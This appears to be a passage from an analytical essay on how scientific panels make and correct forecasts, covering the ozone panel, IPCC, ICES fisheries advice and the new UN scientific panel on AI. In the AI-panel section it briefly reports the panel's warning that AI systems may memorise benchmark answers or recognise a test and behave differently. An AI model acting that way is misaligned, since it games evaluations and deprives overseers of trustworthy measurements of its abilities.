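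The panel was too hopeful about methyl bromide, a gas that farmers use to kill pests in soil. In the 1990s its specialists said that alternatives existed or were close for more than 90 per cent of the uses they examined. Rich countries were supposed to stop most uses in 2005, but that year the United States obtained exemptions for more than a third of the amount it had used in 1991. The last of these exemptions ended only after 2016. The specialists could defend their statement, since an alternative can work in a trial and still be too expensive for a strawberry grower in California. But it would have misled a government that took it to mean farmers would be able to switch.

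Forecasts of this kind may become less frequent. In November 2026, according to the Ozone Secretariat, governments limited the panel's methyl bromide and foam committees to one regular report every two years.

### Temperature

The IPCC projects how much the world would warm under several possible emissions paths, but it does not predict how much coal people will burn. If a projection turns out too high, either the climate responded less than scientists expected or people emitted less than the chosen path assumed. Anyone judging a projection therefore has to compare actual emissions with the assumed ones first.

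Scientists can separate errors in the climate science from errors in the assumed emissions by looking at forcing, the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other influences add to each square metre of the planet. Suppose a model predicts 0.6 degrees of warming from a rise in forcing of 1.5 watts per square metre, or 0.4 degrees per watt. If forcing rises by only 1 watt and the world warms by 0.4 degrees, the prediction was 50 per cent too high. But the model was right about the warming per watt, so the error came from the assumed emissions path.

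In its first report, in 1990, the IPCC projected warming of about 0.3°C per decade, within a range of 0.2 to 0.5, if governments set no new limits on emissions. The world warmed by roughly 0.2°C per decade over the next thirty years, at the bottom of the range. Emissions grew more slowly than the IPCC had assumed, partly because Soviet industry collapsed and methane levels stopped rising for a while. The Montreal Protocol also helped make the forecast too high, because it cut emissions of CFCs, which are powerful greenhouse gases.

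*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared observed warming with 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007, including those in the first four IPCC reports. Ten matched as published, and fourteen matched after correction for the difference between assumed and actual forcing.

The correction relies on estimates of total forcing, which nobody measures directly, and the cooling effect of air pollution is especially uncertain. Scientists who want an old projection to look accurate could choose an estimate that favors it. The ten projections that needed no correction are therefore stronger evidence.

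The IPCC's later projections erred in both directions. In an analysis for the website Carbon Brief, Hausfather (2017) found that the IPCC's second report had projected about 28 per cent less warming than the world experienced from 1990 to 2016. The third projected about 14 per cent less, and the fourth about 8 per cent more. His comparison ended before the record heat of 2023 and 2024. Including those years would make the low projections look worse and the high ones better.

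### Sea level

Satellites have measured sea level continuously since the early 1990s, so scientists have more than thirty years of data to compare with the early IPCC reports.

| IPCC report | Central projection | Measured rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | About 6 cm per decade | About 3 cm per decade |
| 1996 | About 8 cm in 30 years | About 9 cm |
| 2001 and 2007 | About 2 mm a year for 1993–2011 | About 3.2 mm a year |

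In *Evaluating IPCC Projections of Global Sea-Level Change From the Pre-Satellite Era*, Törnqvist, Conrad and colleagues (2025) compared the sea-level projections in the IPCC's 1996 report with the rise that followed. The projected total was only about 1 centimetre too low, which they considered remarkably good for such simple models. But the IPCC had underestimated the rise from the melting ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica by more than 2 centimetres, so its projections for the other sources, such as mountain glaciers and the expansion of warming water, must together have been about a centimetre too high.

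Checking each part of a sea level forecast can reveal errors that cancel out in the total. Errors that cancel out over thirty years may not do so over a hundred, and the ice sheets hold far more water than mountain glaciers do.

An earlier comparison was much less favourable to the IPCC. *Comparing climate projections to observations up to 2011* (Rahmstorf, Foster and Cazenave, 2012) found that sea level had risen about 60 per cent faster than the IPCC's best estimate. The two studies don't conflict, because the IPCC had lowered its near-term projections after 1996, and the older report turned out to be more accurate than its successors.

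The 2007 report also shows that a panel can leave out a known risk. It projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. This range excluded any future acceleration in the flow of ice from the ice sheets into the sea, because the scientists did not think they understood the process well enough to estimate it. They said so in the report, but many readers remembered only the 59 centimetres. In 2013 the IPCC included an estimate for faster ice flow, and the range rose to 26 to 82 centimetres.

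### Do scientists err on the side of "least drama"?

In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argue that cases like this reflect a wider habit, which they call "erring on the side of least drama". They think climate scientists, whom critics often accuse of alarmism, are more likely to understate a danger than to exaggerate it. In their view, scientists are trained to value restraint and scepticism, and a mistaken dramatic claim damages a career more than a mistaken cautious one. A group that must agree on its text can add to this effect by dropping whatever its most cautious members will not accept.

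One of their examples is ozone loss over the Arctic. In February 1992 NASA scientists warned publicly that a hole could open there within weeks. The weather turned warmer, no hole appeared, and critics accused them of scaremongering. Such criticism might make scientists quieter the next time, even though the chemistry behind the warning was sound. Very severe Arctic losses later occurred in the cold springs of 2011 and 2020.

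Sea ice also seemed to support the argument. Stroeve, Holland and colleagues (2007) found in *Arctic sea ice decline* that late-summer ice in the Arctic had shrunk by 7.8 per cent per decade since 1953, about three times the average rate in the models. The ozone forecasts fit the argument as well, since the panel was too optimistic in expecting recovery by 2045.

Other cases cut the other way:

- In 1990 the IPCC expected sea level to rise about twice as fast as it did.
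- Of the 114 model runs that the IPCC examined in 2013, 111 showed more warming between 1998 and 2012 than thermometers recorded.
- Models expected Antarctic sea ice to shrink, but it grew slightly until the mid-2010s, before falling sharply.
- Arctic summer ice has declined much more slowly since about 2007 than in the years before.

The IPCC also greatly overstated the loss of Himalayan glaciers, but that error came from poor checking rather than a model forecast.

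Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that scientists sometimes overpredict. But their evidence is a collection of cases, and someone looking for alarmism could also collect cases of overprediction. A fairer test would list every numerical forecast in a panel's reports before anyone looked at the results, then count the overpredictions and underpredictions. The evidence on temperature forecasts comes closest to such a test, and it shows no clear tendency in either direction.

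The motive is even harder to establish than the direction. Ozone scientists missed the hole because they did not know that reactions on cloud particles mattered, and being bolder would not have changed that. The 2007 sea-level range is better evidence for the thesis, because the scientists knew that ice flow might speed up and still published a range that left this out. Governments approve the IPCC's summary line by line, but they probably had little to do with that choice, because the scientists had already made it in the underlying chapter.

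The thesis seems most convincing for dangers that scientists know about but cannot yet model. If a panel gives no number for such a danger, readers tend to treat it as zero. Fishery scientists make a similar mistake when, for lack of a better figure, they assume that a depleted stock will recover at the usual rate. Both mistakes make the future look better than it should. But scientists can also leave out things that would improve the outlook. This happened in the 1990 climate projections, because scientists could not foresee how far governments would go in banning CFCs.

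### What makes a forecast checkable

These comparisons are possible only when a panel has made a specific projection. If it projected that seas would rise "about 8 centimetres in 30 years", later measurements can show how large the error was. No measurement can show that a warning that seas "could rise substantially" was wrong, so the panel can't learn from it.

The forecast date also has to be near enough for the check to be useful. Scientists will have to wait decades to test the ozone panel's forecast for 2066. The forecast that chlorine would peak in the late 1990s interested politicians less, but scientists could check it within ten years, while governments were still making decisions based on the same models. A panel that publishes a distant forecast can add a few nearer ones from the same model.

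Forecasters also need to publish the conditions their forecasts assume. The IPCC's 1990 projection was too warm, and we can trace most of the error to emissions only because the IPCC had published the emissions path it had assumed. Without that record, its defenders and critics could not have settled whether emissions or the science was to blame. The methyl bromide forecast omitted one such condition, the price farmers would pay.

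Finally, checking an assessment requires measurements by people outside the panel. Scientists have measured ozone at the South Pole with the same type of instrument since 1962, long before anyone had reason to dispute the readings. Several research groups estimate global temperature separately, so comparing their results would reveal an error by any one of them. Few fisheries have measurements like these to check assessments against.

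*Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (Arete News, 2026) reports a WMO warning that the world is losing its ability to track the ozone layer's recovery as monitoring stations close. The remaining stations are still finding problems. When governments met in Kigali in November 2026, scientists told them that the air contained more HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas, than countries' reports could explain. The governments asked the science panel for more analysis and encouraged one another to share data. They also discussed new stations in regions that have few, especially in the Global South, but the Ozone Secretariat reports that they could not agree on the arrangements for host countries and adopted no decision.

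## Finding and correcting mistakes

Later measurements can reveal a mistake, but often only after governments have acted on it for years. Scientific bodies therefore check drafts before publishing them, and they need a way to replace any wrong figures that get through. ICES has an elaborate system of checks and has had to use it publicly several times.

### The checks a draft goes through

Scientists begin an ICES assessment by compiling each country's catch reports and checking them for gaps, double counting and implausible totals. They can also use a different figure when they do not believe the official one. The ICES estimate of the 2005 catch in *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14* (2025) includes about 66,000 tonnes, 12 per cent of the total, that countries had not officially reported. These checks work less well when false reporting was widespread and happened long ago.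 ICES suspects considerable under-reporting of mackerel before 2000, so its model gives those catches very little weight.

Every few years ICES holds a benchmark, a peer review of the data and methods for one stock. Two outside reviewers and then an oversight group read the report of the 2025 mackerel benchmark before the advisory committee approved it, according to the Pelagic Advisory Council's *MIRIA preparatory meeting statement* (2026). The council represents fishing companies and other interest groups in the European Union. A benchmark is a good place to question assumptions such as the natural death rate, but reviewers who study a method and its results can easily miss a programming mistake. Benchmarks can also come late. The report of the 2024 horse mackerel benchmark called the process "reactive to the degrading quality of the update assessments rather than proactive".

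Between benchmarks, a working group runs the approved method each year with new data, and its members audit the results. They may notice a wrong file or a mistyped number, but they have less reason to look for flaws in the method, because their job is to apply it. The Pelagic Advisory Council says some stocks get too little attention because the institute responsible has other priorities. It wants each stock to have several assessors, ideally from different institutes.

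A drafting group then turns the results into advice, and the advisory committee approves it. Both groups review many stocks, so they can tell when one working group has applied a rule differently from the others, but they know less about each model than the people who ran it.

Outsiders occasionally review a whole organisation, as three experts did for the Atlantic tuna commission in 2008. Such reviewers can spot weak procedures that insiders have come to accept, but they rarely redo any calculations. None of these groups does the work of the pessimistic "red team" that Edgar and colleagues propose.

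### The Northern Shelf cod correction

In June 2024 ICES advised fleets to catch no more than 19,321 tonnes of cod in 2025 from the Northern Shelf stock, which lives in the North Sea and neighbouring waters. On 1 November it lowered that figure by about a fifth, to 15,511 tonnes. ICES's *Advice explainer* (2024), published the same day, describes what had gone wrong.

Scientists use one model to estimate the number of cod and another to forecast how the stock will change. The mistake was in the forecasting model, which returned to long-term averages for natural deaths, maturity and weight sooner than its designers intended. As with eastern Baltic cod, the forecast assumed too few natural deaths, so it overestimated how many fish would be left to catch. The mistake did not affect the first model, so ICES did not have to change its estimate of the cod stock.

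Scientists had built the forecasting model for the 2023 benchmark because the new assessment treated the cod as three separate substocks. The benchmark's reviewers missed the mistake, and so did everyone who checked the advice in June. ICES explains that the faulty values were hard to extract from the model.

A group that studies mixed fisheries, in which boats catch several species at once, found the problem in October. It routinely checks the forecast for each stock by reproducing it with its own model, and its values for cod did not match. It traced the cause together with the working group responsible for the cod assessment. Experts reviewed the new forecast, and the advisory committee approved it.

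The correction affected all three substocks. For the north-western one, the advised catch fell from 12,158 tonnes to 9,920 tonnes. The correction came in time for that month's negotiations, and the EU, Norway and the United Kingdom used the lower total, according to the Scottish Government's *European Union, Norway and the United Kingdom*. The same faulty model had produced the previous year's advice, but the correction probably came too late for that, because fleets had already taken most of their 2024 catch.

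Several groups read the cod advice without finding the mistake before another group redid the calculation and found it. ICES has since added the hidden values to the model's standard output and plans to include independent forecasts in its audits. These forecasts should catch similar mistakes, provided the team making them does not copy the first team's code or assumptions.

### Why the mackerel advice keeps changing

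The advice for north-east Atlantic mackerel has changed much more than the cod advice, and mostly for different reasons. In September 2018 ICES advised catching no more than 318,403 tonnes in 2019, 42 per cent below its advice for the year before. Fishing groups disputed the figure. The model had given heavy weight to a short series of data from electronic tags, which scientists put into live mackerel and scanners detect at processing plants. After a special review changed how the model used and weighted these data, ICES raised its advice to 770,358 tonnes in May 2019.

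| Year of catch | ICES advice (tonnes) | Catch (tonnes) | Catch above advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 550,948 | 1,023,779 | 86% |
| 2019 | 318,403, revised to 770,358 | 838,441 | 9% above the revised figure |
| 2020 | 922,064 | 1,031,828 | 12% |
| 2021 | 852,284 | 1,082,656 | 27% |
| 2022 | 794,920 | 1,046,702 | 32% |
| 2023 | 782,066 | 1,056,526 | 35% |
| 2024 | 739,386 | 897,701 | 21% |
| 2025 | 576,958 | About 755,000 (forecast) | 31% |
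| 2026 | 174,357 | About 397,000 (forecast) | More than 125% |
| 2027 | 352,938 | | |

The catch advised for 2026 was 70 per cent lower than for 2025, even though the 2025 benchmark had raised the estimated size of the stock, mostly by assuming more natural deaths. The benchmark also raised the reference points used to judge the stock's condition, so its condition was still poor despite the larger estimate. ICES put the breeding stock at 2.74 million tonnes, below the limit of 3.07 million under which it considers reproduction at risk.

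When a stock falls below a higher reference point, which for mackerel is 4.12 million tonnes, ICES normally lowers the fishing rate in proportion. That would have allowed a catch of 299,010 tonnes, but ICES also wants at least an even chance that a stock below the lower limit will be back above it after the fishing year. It calculated that catching 299,010 tonnes would leave a 57 per cent chance of the stock still being below the limit in 2027. Cutting the catch to 174,357 tonnes reduced that chance to 50 per cent, and even a halt to fishing would have reduced it only to 39 per cent.

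These odds depended on an assumption about young fish. Two- and three-year-olds made up more than 40 per cent of the breeding stock forecast for 2027, and ICES had to assume their numbers because nobody had counted them yet. The working group wanted to use the average number of young fish since 2014, as the benchmark had recommended. The drafting group instead used the average since 2017, which left out three fairly good years. According to the Pelagic Advisory Council, the working group had considered this option and found no scientific reason for it, and ICES had not yet published the new guidelines behind the change.

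The council accepted the final catch figure but objected that the drafting group had overruled the specialists. The drafting group had a reasonable argument, since the poorer years were also the most recent. But such an important choice should have gone back to the working group, with both versions and the reasons published. Norway, the United Kingdom, Iceland and the Faroe Islands instead chose the 299,010 tonnes for themselves. WeAreAquaculture's *Norway, UK, Iceland and Faroe Islands agree to a 48% reduction* reports that the Faroese government said this followed ICES's own principle for setting catches. The European Commission's *North-East Atlantic fisheries sway over serious disagreements on sustainable fishing* (2025) reports that the EU had wanted the lower figure, but most members of the regional fisheries commission opposed it.

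On 30 September 2026 ICES doubled its advice, to 352,938 tonnes for 2027. *Maquereau : les scientifiques recommandent une baisse des captures de 11% dans l'Atlantique* (2026), an AFP report carried by Lecourrier.vn, explains that the stock was slightly larger than expected and that there were twice as many fish over the age of two. ICES now puts the breeding stock at 3.2 million tonnes, about 16 per cent more than it had forecast for 2026. *Kvoteråd for pelagiske arter 2027* (2026), from Norway's marine research institute, Havforskningsinstituttet, points out that this small difference had a large effect because it took the stock just over the limit. Near such a limit, an ordinary error in an estimate can double or halve the advice even if no one has made a mistake.

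### How much of the mackerel decline was real

Changes in the assessment model make the mackerel stock's history hard to follow. Nordsøposten's *Den laveste anbefaling for makrelkvote i et årti*, a Danish report on the 2024 assessment, put the breeding stock at over 7 million tonnes in 2014 and under 2.8 million in 2024. AFP's figures from the latest assessment are nearly 13 million tonnes in 2014 and 3 million in 2025. Scientists have almost doubled their estimate for 2014, but both assessments show that the stock has lost well over half its weight, so the decline is not a product of the new model.

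From 2010 onwards, fleets contributed to the decline by catching an average of 39 per cent more than ICES advised. Governments could not agree on shares after mackerel spread north into Icelandic and Faroese waters, so each set its own quota, and the total exceeded the advice. Between 2014 and 2024, the catch exceeded the advice by about 3 million tonnes in total, while the breeding stock shrank by roughly 10 million tonnes on the latest figures. The difference suggests that overfishing was only part of the cause, although the two amounts are not directly comparable, because some of the extra fish would have died anyway and others would have grown and bred. The Norwegian scientists Espen Johnsen and Are Salthaug told FiskerForum that the main reason for the decline between 2013 and 2022 was a shortage of young fish.

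The improvement suggests that the drafting group was too pessimistic about young fish, at least for that year. *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase* (Strong, 2026) quotes Ian Gatt, who chairs a Scottish mackerel industry group, as saying that the improvement "vindicates" the governments that set the higher limit for 2026. But those governments did not cause the increase in young fish, most of which had hatched before the decision. If the drafting group had been right, the higher catch would have made recovery less likely.

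The outcome may still encourage governments that remember 2019 and 2026 to ignore the next advice for a deep cut and wait for better figures. For 2019, the EU, Norway and the Faroe Islands had set a limit of 653,438 tonnes, more than twice the original advice, but the revised advice was higher than their limit. But governments also ignored the advice every year from 2020 to 2025, and no revision in that period removed the danger to the stock. Fishnews reports that the coastal states agreed to keep the total catch for 2027 to 352,900 tonnes but again could not agree on how to divide it.

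### The Himalayan glaciers

Readers could detect the IPCC's best-known mistake without a model or new data, because two consecutive sentences contradicted each other. Its 2007 report on the effects of climate change gave a "very high" likelihood that Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 or sooner if warming continued at the current rate. In the next sentence, the report said their area would probably shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year.

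David Saltz, an Israeli ecologist who reviewed the draft, noticed that two sentences contradicted each other. "100,000? You just said it will disappear," he wrote, according to Scientific American. Both sentences stayed in the report. The authors had to respond to comments, and review editors were supposed to check that they did so properly, but nobody went back to the original sources. Governments did not catch the problem either, because they approve only the summary line by line, and this passage was in a chapter.

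In November 2009, the Canadian glaciologist Graham Cogley traced the 2035 claim about Himalayan glaciers, more than two years after it was published, to a news report about an unpublished study and an article estimating that glaciers could shrink to a fifth of their area by 2350. Someone had apparently turned 2350 into 2035, as MIT Technology Review's *Climate change authority admits mistake* (2010) explains. The article's figure of 500,000 square kilometres also covered all glaciers outside the polar regions, a far larger area than Himalayan glaciers cover.

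The IPCC's chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, made matters worse. He dismissed a much less alarming Indian government report by the glaciologist V. K. Raina as "voodoo science", according to Scientific American's *IPCC Finally Acknowledges Its “Himalayan Blunder”*, and defended the IPCC as a sober body whose work governments verified. By late January 2010 he was calling the claim "a regrettable error" and blaming a failure to follow established procedures (Nair, 2010, *Glacier alarm 'regrettable error'*).

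In March the UN and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the panel's procedures. The reviewers, led by the economist Harold Shapiro, reported in August that authors and review editors had not taken some comments on the glacier passage seriously enough. They also criticised the IPCC's slow response, according to Skeptical Science, a website that defends mainstream climate science. They did not re-examine the panel's scientific conclusions (PBS, *Review Puts U.N. Climate Panel on the Hot Seat*, 2010), so the review could not show how many similar mistakes remained.

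According to Science News' *Academies recommend that IPCC make changes*, the reviewers wanted stronger review editors, more openness, and an executive committee that could act between governments' yearly meetings. They also found that the IPCC had no rigorous policy on conflicts of interest, and thought two terms, or 12 years, was too long for a chair. Down To Earth's *IPCC in for change of climate* reports that Pachauri welcomed the recommendations but would not resign.

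Governments adopted many of the changes in 2010 and 2011. They set up the executive committee, approved a conflict-of-interest policy, tightened the rules on unpublished sources and limited leaders to one term in the same post, though they allowed exceptions. But they did not create the post of executive director that the reviewers had proposed or put outsiders on the executive committee, and Pachauri remained chair until 2015.

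They also adopted a procedure for correcting published reports. It covers mistakes that authors could have avoided with the information they had at the time, and excludes later discoveries and differences of opinion. By that standard, the glacier date and the cod forecast were errors. The larger mackerel estimate of 2025 was mainly a scientific revision, and the choice of years for counting young mackerel was a matter of judgement.

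### The cost of correcting mistakes in public

Critics can use an admitted mistake against the body that made it. Opponents of climate policy treated one bad paragraph as evidence against climate science in general, and Shapiro said the errors "did dent the credibility of the process", as Inside Climate News' *IPCC Procedures Get Tough Rebuke from Distinguished Panel* reports. The Pelagic Advisory Council complained that the mackerel dispute had shifted attention from rebuilding the stock to the credibility of ICES.

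Repeated revisions can also weaken later warnings. In 2026 ICES advised cutting the cod catch on the Faroe Plateau by 91 per cent, from 6,075 tonnes to 552. Local.fo's *Extreme cod quota proposal sparks debate over fisheries advice* (2026) reports critics' objections that politicians had largely ignored advice to make deep cuts in the past and the cod had recovered anyway. The critics also complained that nobody independent checks the advice. A few lucky recoveries do not show that the new warning is wrong, but the complaint about independent checks is harder to answer if outsiders cannot repeat the calculations.

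Hiding a mistake usually does more harm than admitting it. If ICES had kept quiet about the cod forecast, fleets would have been allowed to catch nearly a quarter more than under the corrected advice, and the same model could have misled the next year's advice. Concealment also fails if someone else finds the mistake. Outsiders found the one in the glacier report, and the IPCC's defensiveness gave people a second reason to distrust the panel. ICES found its own mistake, published both figures and the cause together, and had an approved replacement ready. Governments accepted the new figure within weeks, although it meant less fish for their fleets. The cod correction was less politically charged than the glacier claim, so ICES's handling cannot fully explain the better reception.

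Readers also need to know what kind of change has been made. In 2025 an advisory panel to Norway's marine research institute asked for clear explanations whenever catch advice or methods change (Havforskningsinstituttet, 2025). ICES's records don't always make this clear. Its database marks the 2025 cod advice as corrected and gives the reason, but the history of advice in its 2025 mackerel document lists only the revised figure for 2019, without noting that ICES had first published one less than half as large.

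## The international scientific panels on AI today

Two international groups of scientists now report to governments on AI. The older group published its first full report only in January 2025, so researchers cannot yet test the groups' forecasts as they have tested old assessments of cod and sea level. But researchers can already examine how the groups work and whether they make claims that can be checked later.

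### The UN panel's mandate

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence in August 2025, when it adopted the resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) without a vote. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years and elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. Each year they must publish a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. They can also publish shorter briefs on particular themes, and they update the Assembly up to twice a year.

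The resolution excludes military AI from the panel's work. An AI system that can find security flaws in a hospital's software can probably find them in an army's too, but the panel may assess only the civilian risk. The resolution also limits the panel to "synthesizing and analysing existing research". It gives members no power to demand records from AI companies or to test their systems, so the panel, like a tuna committee that has fishing logbooks but no observers or survey ships, has to rely on information from others.

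Governments left most of the AI panel's procedure undecided. *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, notes that the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity each have a plenary of member governments that sets rules for conflicts of interest and preparing reports. The AI panel has no such plenary, because governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague resolution. The panel therefore avoids the line-by-line approval that led to the removal of the IPCC's graphs in 2014. But the resolution does not specify when a member with a conflict of interest must step aside, or what happens when members disagree.

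It also provides no new money. The UN must support the panel "within existing resources", and donors may contribute voluntarily if their contributions are made public. When a journalist pointed out that the UN had no spare resources, Secretary-General António Guterres replied that he was sure of finding funding, according to a United Nations transcript. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private philanthropic fund, contributed money or services. The panel's secretariat acknowledges that the panel could not have done its work without them.

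The choice of secretariat was also contentious. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that governments were unwilling to give the job to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and wanted to draw on a wider group of UN agencies. The office coordinates the secretariat anyway, and staff from several other agencies help.

### Choosing the 40 members

The Secretary-General had to hold an open call with published criteria, consider governments' nominations and recommend 40 people. No more than two could share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees could not serve. More than 2,600 people applied or were nominated, according to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, and three UN bodies reviewed them. The members come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States.

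The Assembly therefore received 40 names for 40 seats. It appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, said her government would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence. She also objected that the UN had chosen the panel in a "nontransparent way".

The panel cannot make rules on AI and is not supposed to recommend them, so governments cede no authority over AI to it. An authoritarian government could still try to influence the findings through a member, which is one reason the rules for handling disagreement matter. The complaint about transparency is stronger because, although the selection criteria were public, the resolution did not require Guterres to explain why he preferred one qualified candidate to another.

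Some supporters also had concerns. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Ukraine backed the initiative but raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated. The United Kingdom said governments would use the panel's reports widely only if they trusted its independence and rigour.

Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and members must keep those disclosures up to date. The resolution requires donations to be published but does not require the UN to publish the disclosures. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists the private sector among the members' backgrounds. At a briefing in June 2026, the European Union asked how the panel managed conflicts in practice, given that many members had ties to large technology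 companies, AI laboratories or national research institutes (United Nations, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). The EU also wanted safeguards to keep those organisations out of the panel's internal discussions.

### How the panel wrote its first report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released its preliminary report on 1 July, less than four months after its first meeting. Members met in Madrid for three days in April and held more than 60 meetings online. Maria Ressa, the journalist who co-chairs the panel, told reporters that members wrote the text in "about a month and a half", according to a United Nations transcript. The ozone panels, by comparison, publish a full assessment every four years.

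Members divided the work among seven groups, which covered subjects from AI science and the economy to human rights and child safety. Any member could read every group's drafts and attend its meetings. A smaller editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each of the seven, made urgent decisions about the text.

The report's 386 numbered references include journal articles, papers not yet peer-reviewed, and documents from AI companies. The panel's account of cyber risks relies partly on what the AI company Anthropic published about its own model, Mythos, which reportedly found a 27-year-old flaw in a widely trusted operating system. The account also cites figures from Mozilla, maker of the Firefox browser, on how many security fixes it made with the help of such models. Because Mozilla is a separate company, its figures give readers a partial check on Anthropic's claims. But the panel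 acknowledges that government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share.

The panel's description of its process does not mention outside review. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist and other co-chair, told the Assembly in June that the panel might set up a way to consult outside experts. Members could criticise one another's drafts, but that is a weaker check than the IPCC's two rounds of review.

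According to Ressa, the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation, and the published text was "the minimum we all agree on", which she called "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". The report's disclaimer describes a looser standard, a "broad consensus" in which no member has to endorse every point. On Ressa's account, one determined member could keep a finding out, but under the disclaimer the others could apparently include it anyway. Readers cannot tell which standard the panel applied, because it does not record dissenting views.

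Ressa may be right that negotiation removed the more alarming claims. This would fit the argument by Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues that groups of scientists tend to err on the side of least drama. But negotiation can also remove bold claims about AI's benefits. To test her description, outsiders would need to see what the members left out.

The panel is more open about disagreement in the research it reviewed. It reports that employment among young American workers in jobs exposed to AI fell by roughly 15 per cent relative to others, while Danish data showed almost no effect on jobs or wages. The forecasts it cites for AI's economic impact range from a productivity gain of less than 1 per cent over ten years to a tenfold rise in output under full automation. It lists labour markets, productivity and biological misuse among the subjects on which it cannot draw confident conclusions.

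### Can anyone check the findings?

The panel reports that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for AI, rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. This finding is easy to check, but it is harder to know how much a higher score means. The panel warns that a system may have memorised published answers, or may recognise a test and behave differently.

Other findings are less precise than they could be. The panel cites a study showing that the length of software tasks AI systems can complete has been "doubling every four to seven months". If this continues, the panel expects AI agents, which can plan and act with little supervision, to "soon" complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. It could have used the same study to give dates. For example, going from ten-hour tasks to tasks that fill a 40-hour working week would take two doublings,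 or 8 months at the faster rate and 14 at the slower one. Scientists could have checked such a forecast in little more than a year.

At the other extreme, the panel warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and efforts to manage its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The warning may well be justified, but no event could prove it wrong, and the panel does not estimate how likely such outcomes are.

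The discussion of AI's future also obscures some of the uncertainty that Bengio described when he presented the report. He told reporters that progress might stall, continue at its present pace or speed up as AI systems help design their successors, and that nobody knew which would happen. The panel writes in the report that the field is advancing towards "ultimately, self-improving systems". It divides the future into short, medium and long term, but gives no dates or probabilities.

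A careful outside reviewer might also have caught several inconsistencies in the text.

| Subject | One passage | Another passage, or the figures given |
|---|---|---|
| New kinds of work | Over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945 | About 60% of US employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940 |
| Automated laboratories | More than a tenfold increase in the speed of materials discovery | More than a tenfold increase in the data that laboratories produce |
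| Deepfakes, or realistic AI fakes | About 99% of deepfake videos target women and girls | Women are the vast majority of targets in deepfake pornography |
| Security fixes in Firefox | A 1,000% increase | A rise from 20–30 a month to 423, which is over 1,300% |

The differences affect what readers will conclude. A laboratory that produces ten times as much data does not necessarily discover materials ten times as fast, and a figure for American jobs may not apply to the rest of the world. Both mistakes are in the executive summary, the part that busy officials are most likely to read. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's web page for the report, *Preliminary Report*, lists the summary in six languages but the full text only in English and French. People who read the summary in Arabic, Chinese, Russian or Spanish therefore can't check it against a full text in the same language.

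None of these slips undermines the panel's main warnings, but the IPCC's damaging mistake about Himalayan glaciers was also a contradiction that readers could see. The AI panel has promised to update its report as evidence changes, but its founding resolution includes no procedure for corrections.

### Criticism and the Geneva dialogue

A week after the report appeared, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel had not shown how it secured its independence from industry or governments. Without independence, they wrote, the panel would be hard to distinguish from the many interest groups trying to influence AI policy. In its report, the panel answers such doubts by noting that each member has promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. But a scientist can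 keep that promise and still favour an employer's interests.

The panel also depends on the UN, which runs its secretariat. Nine UN officials served as rapporteurs for the report, and three people from the UN's university helped with editing and drafting. The drafting staff answered to the panel on content, which should limit the UN's influence. But the report describes a UN-based forum as "one promising option" for continuing talks between governments, scientists and AI companies, and suggests that a global AI fund proposed by the Secretary-General "may help". The members may have reached these views on their own, but the panel's ties to the UN give readers reason to look closely at its favorable comments on UN projects.

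These passages also come close to recommending policy, which the panel is not supposed to do. Elsewhere the report states more directly that "legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems". At the launch, however, journalists criticised the panel for avoiding recommendations. One asked why it had not called for an international body to examine new models before companies release them. Another argued that the IPCC had spent decades explaining climate science without getting governments to act. Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the panel and "pollute" its ability to provide evidence. He cited the wrangling over the IPCC's summaries as a warning.

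Many governments had hoped for recommendations too. At the June briefing, the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, asked whether the report would include "concrete and actionable" ones. The group wanted to know how poorer countries could get access to AI technology and pay for it. The panel mostly answered by describing the problem, saying that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China has 15 per cent and all other countries share the rest.

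Governments had only five days to read the report before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva on 6 July. Estonia and El Salvador co-chaired the two-day meeting. Under the founding resolution, governments hear a presentation of the panel's report and discuss policy, and the co-chairs write a summary. Governments do not have to approve or reject the report, or respond to particular findings. This protected the text from government editing, but it also let governments ignore warnings without explaining why.

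### The International AI Safety Report

The other international assessment, the *International AI Safety Report*, began outside the UN. Britain commissioned Bengio to chair it after hosting a summit on AI safety in November 2023, according to the notice for the report. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025, and the second in February 2026, five months before the UN panel's report.

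| | UN panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | General Assembly resolution | Commission from the UK government |
| Subject | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military | Capabilities and risks of advanced AI, and ways to manage them |
| Writers | 40 members whom the General Assembly appointed | Independent experts working under one chair |
| Governments' role | Appoint the members and question the co-chairs | Nominate advisers |
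| Final say over the text | The panel | The chair and writers |

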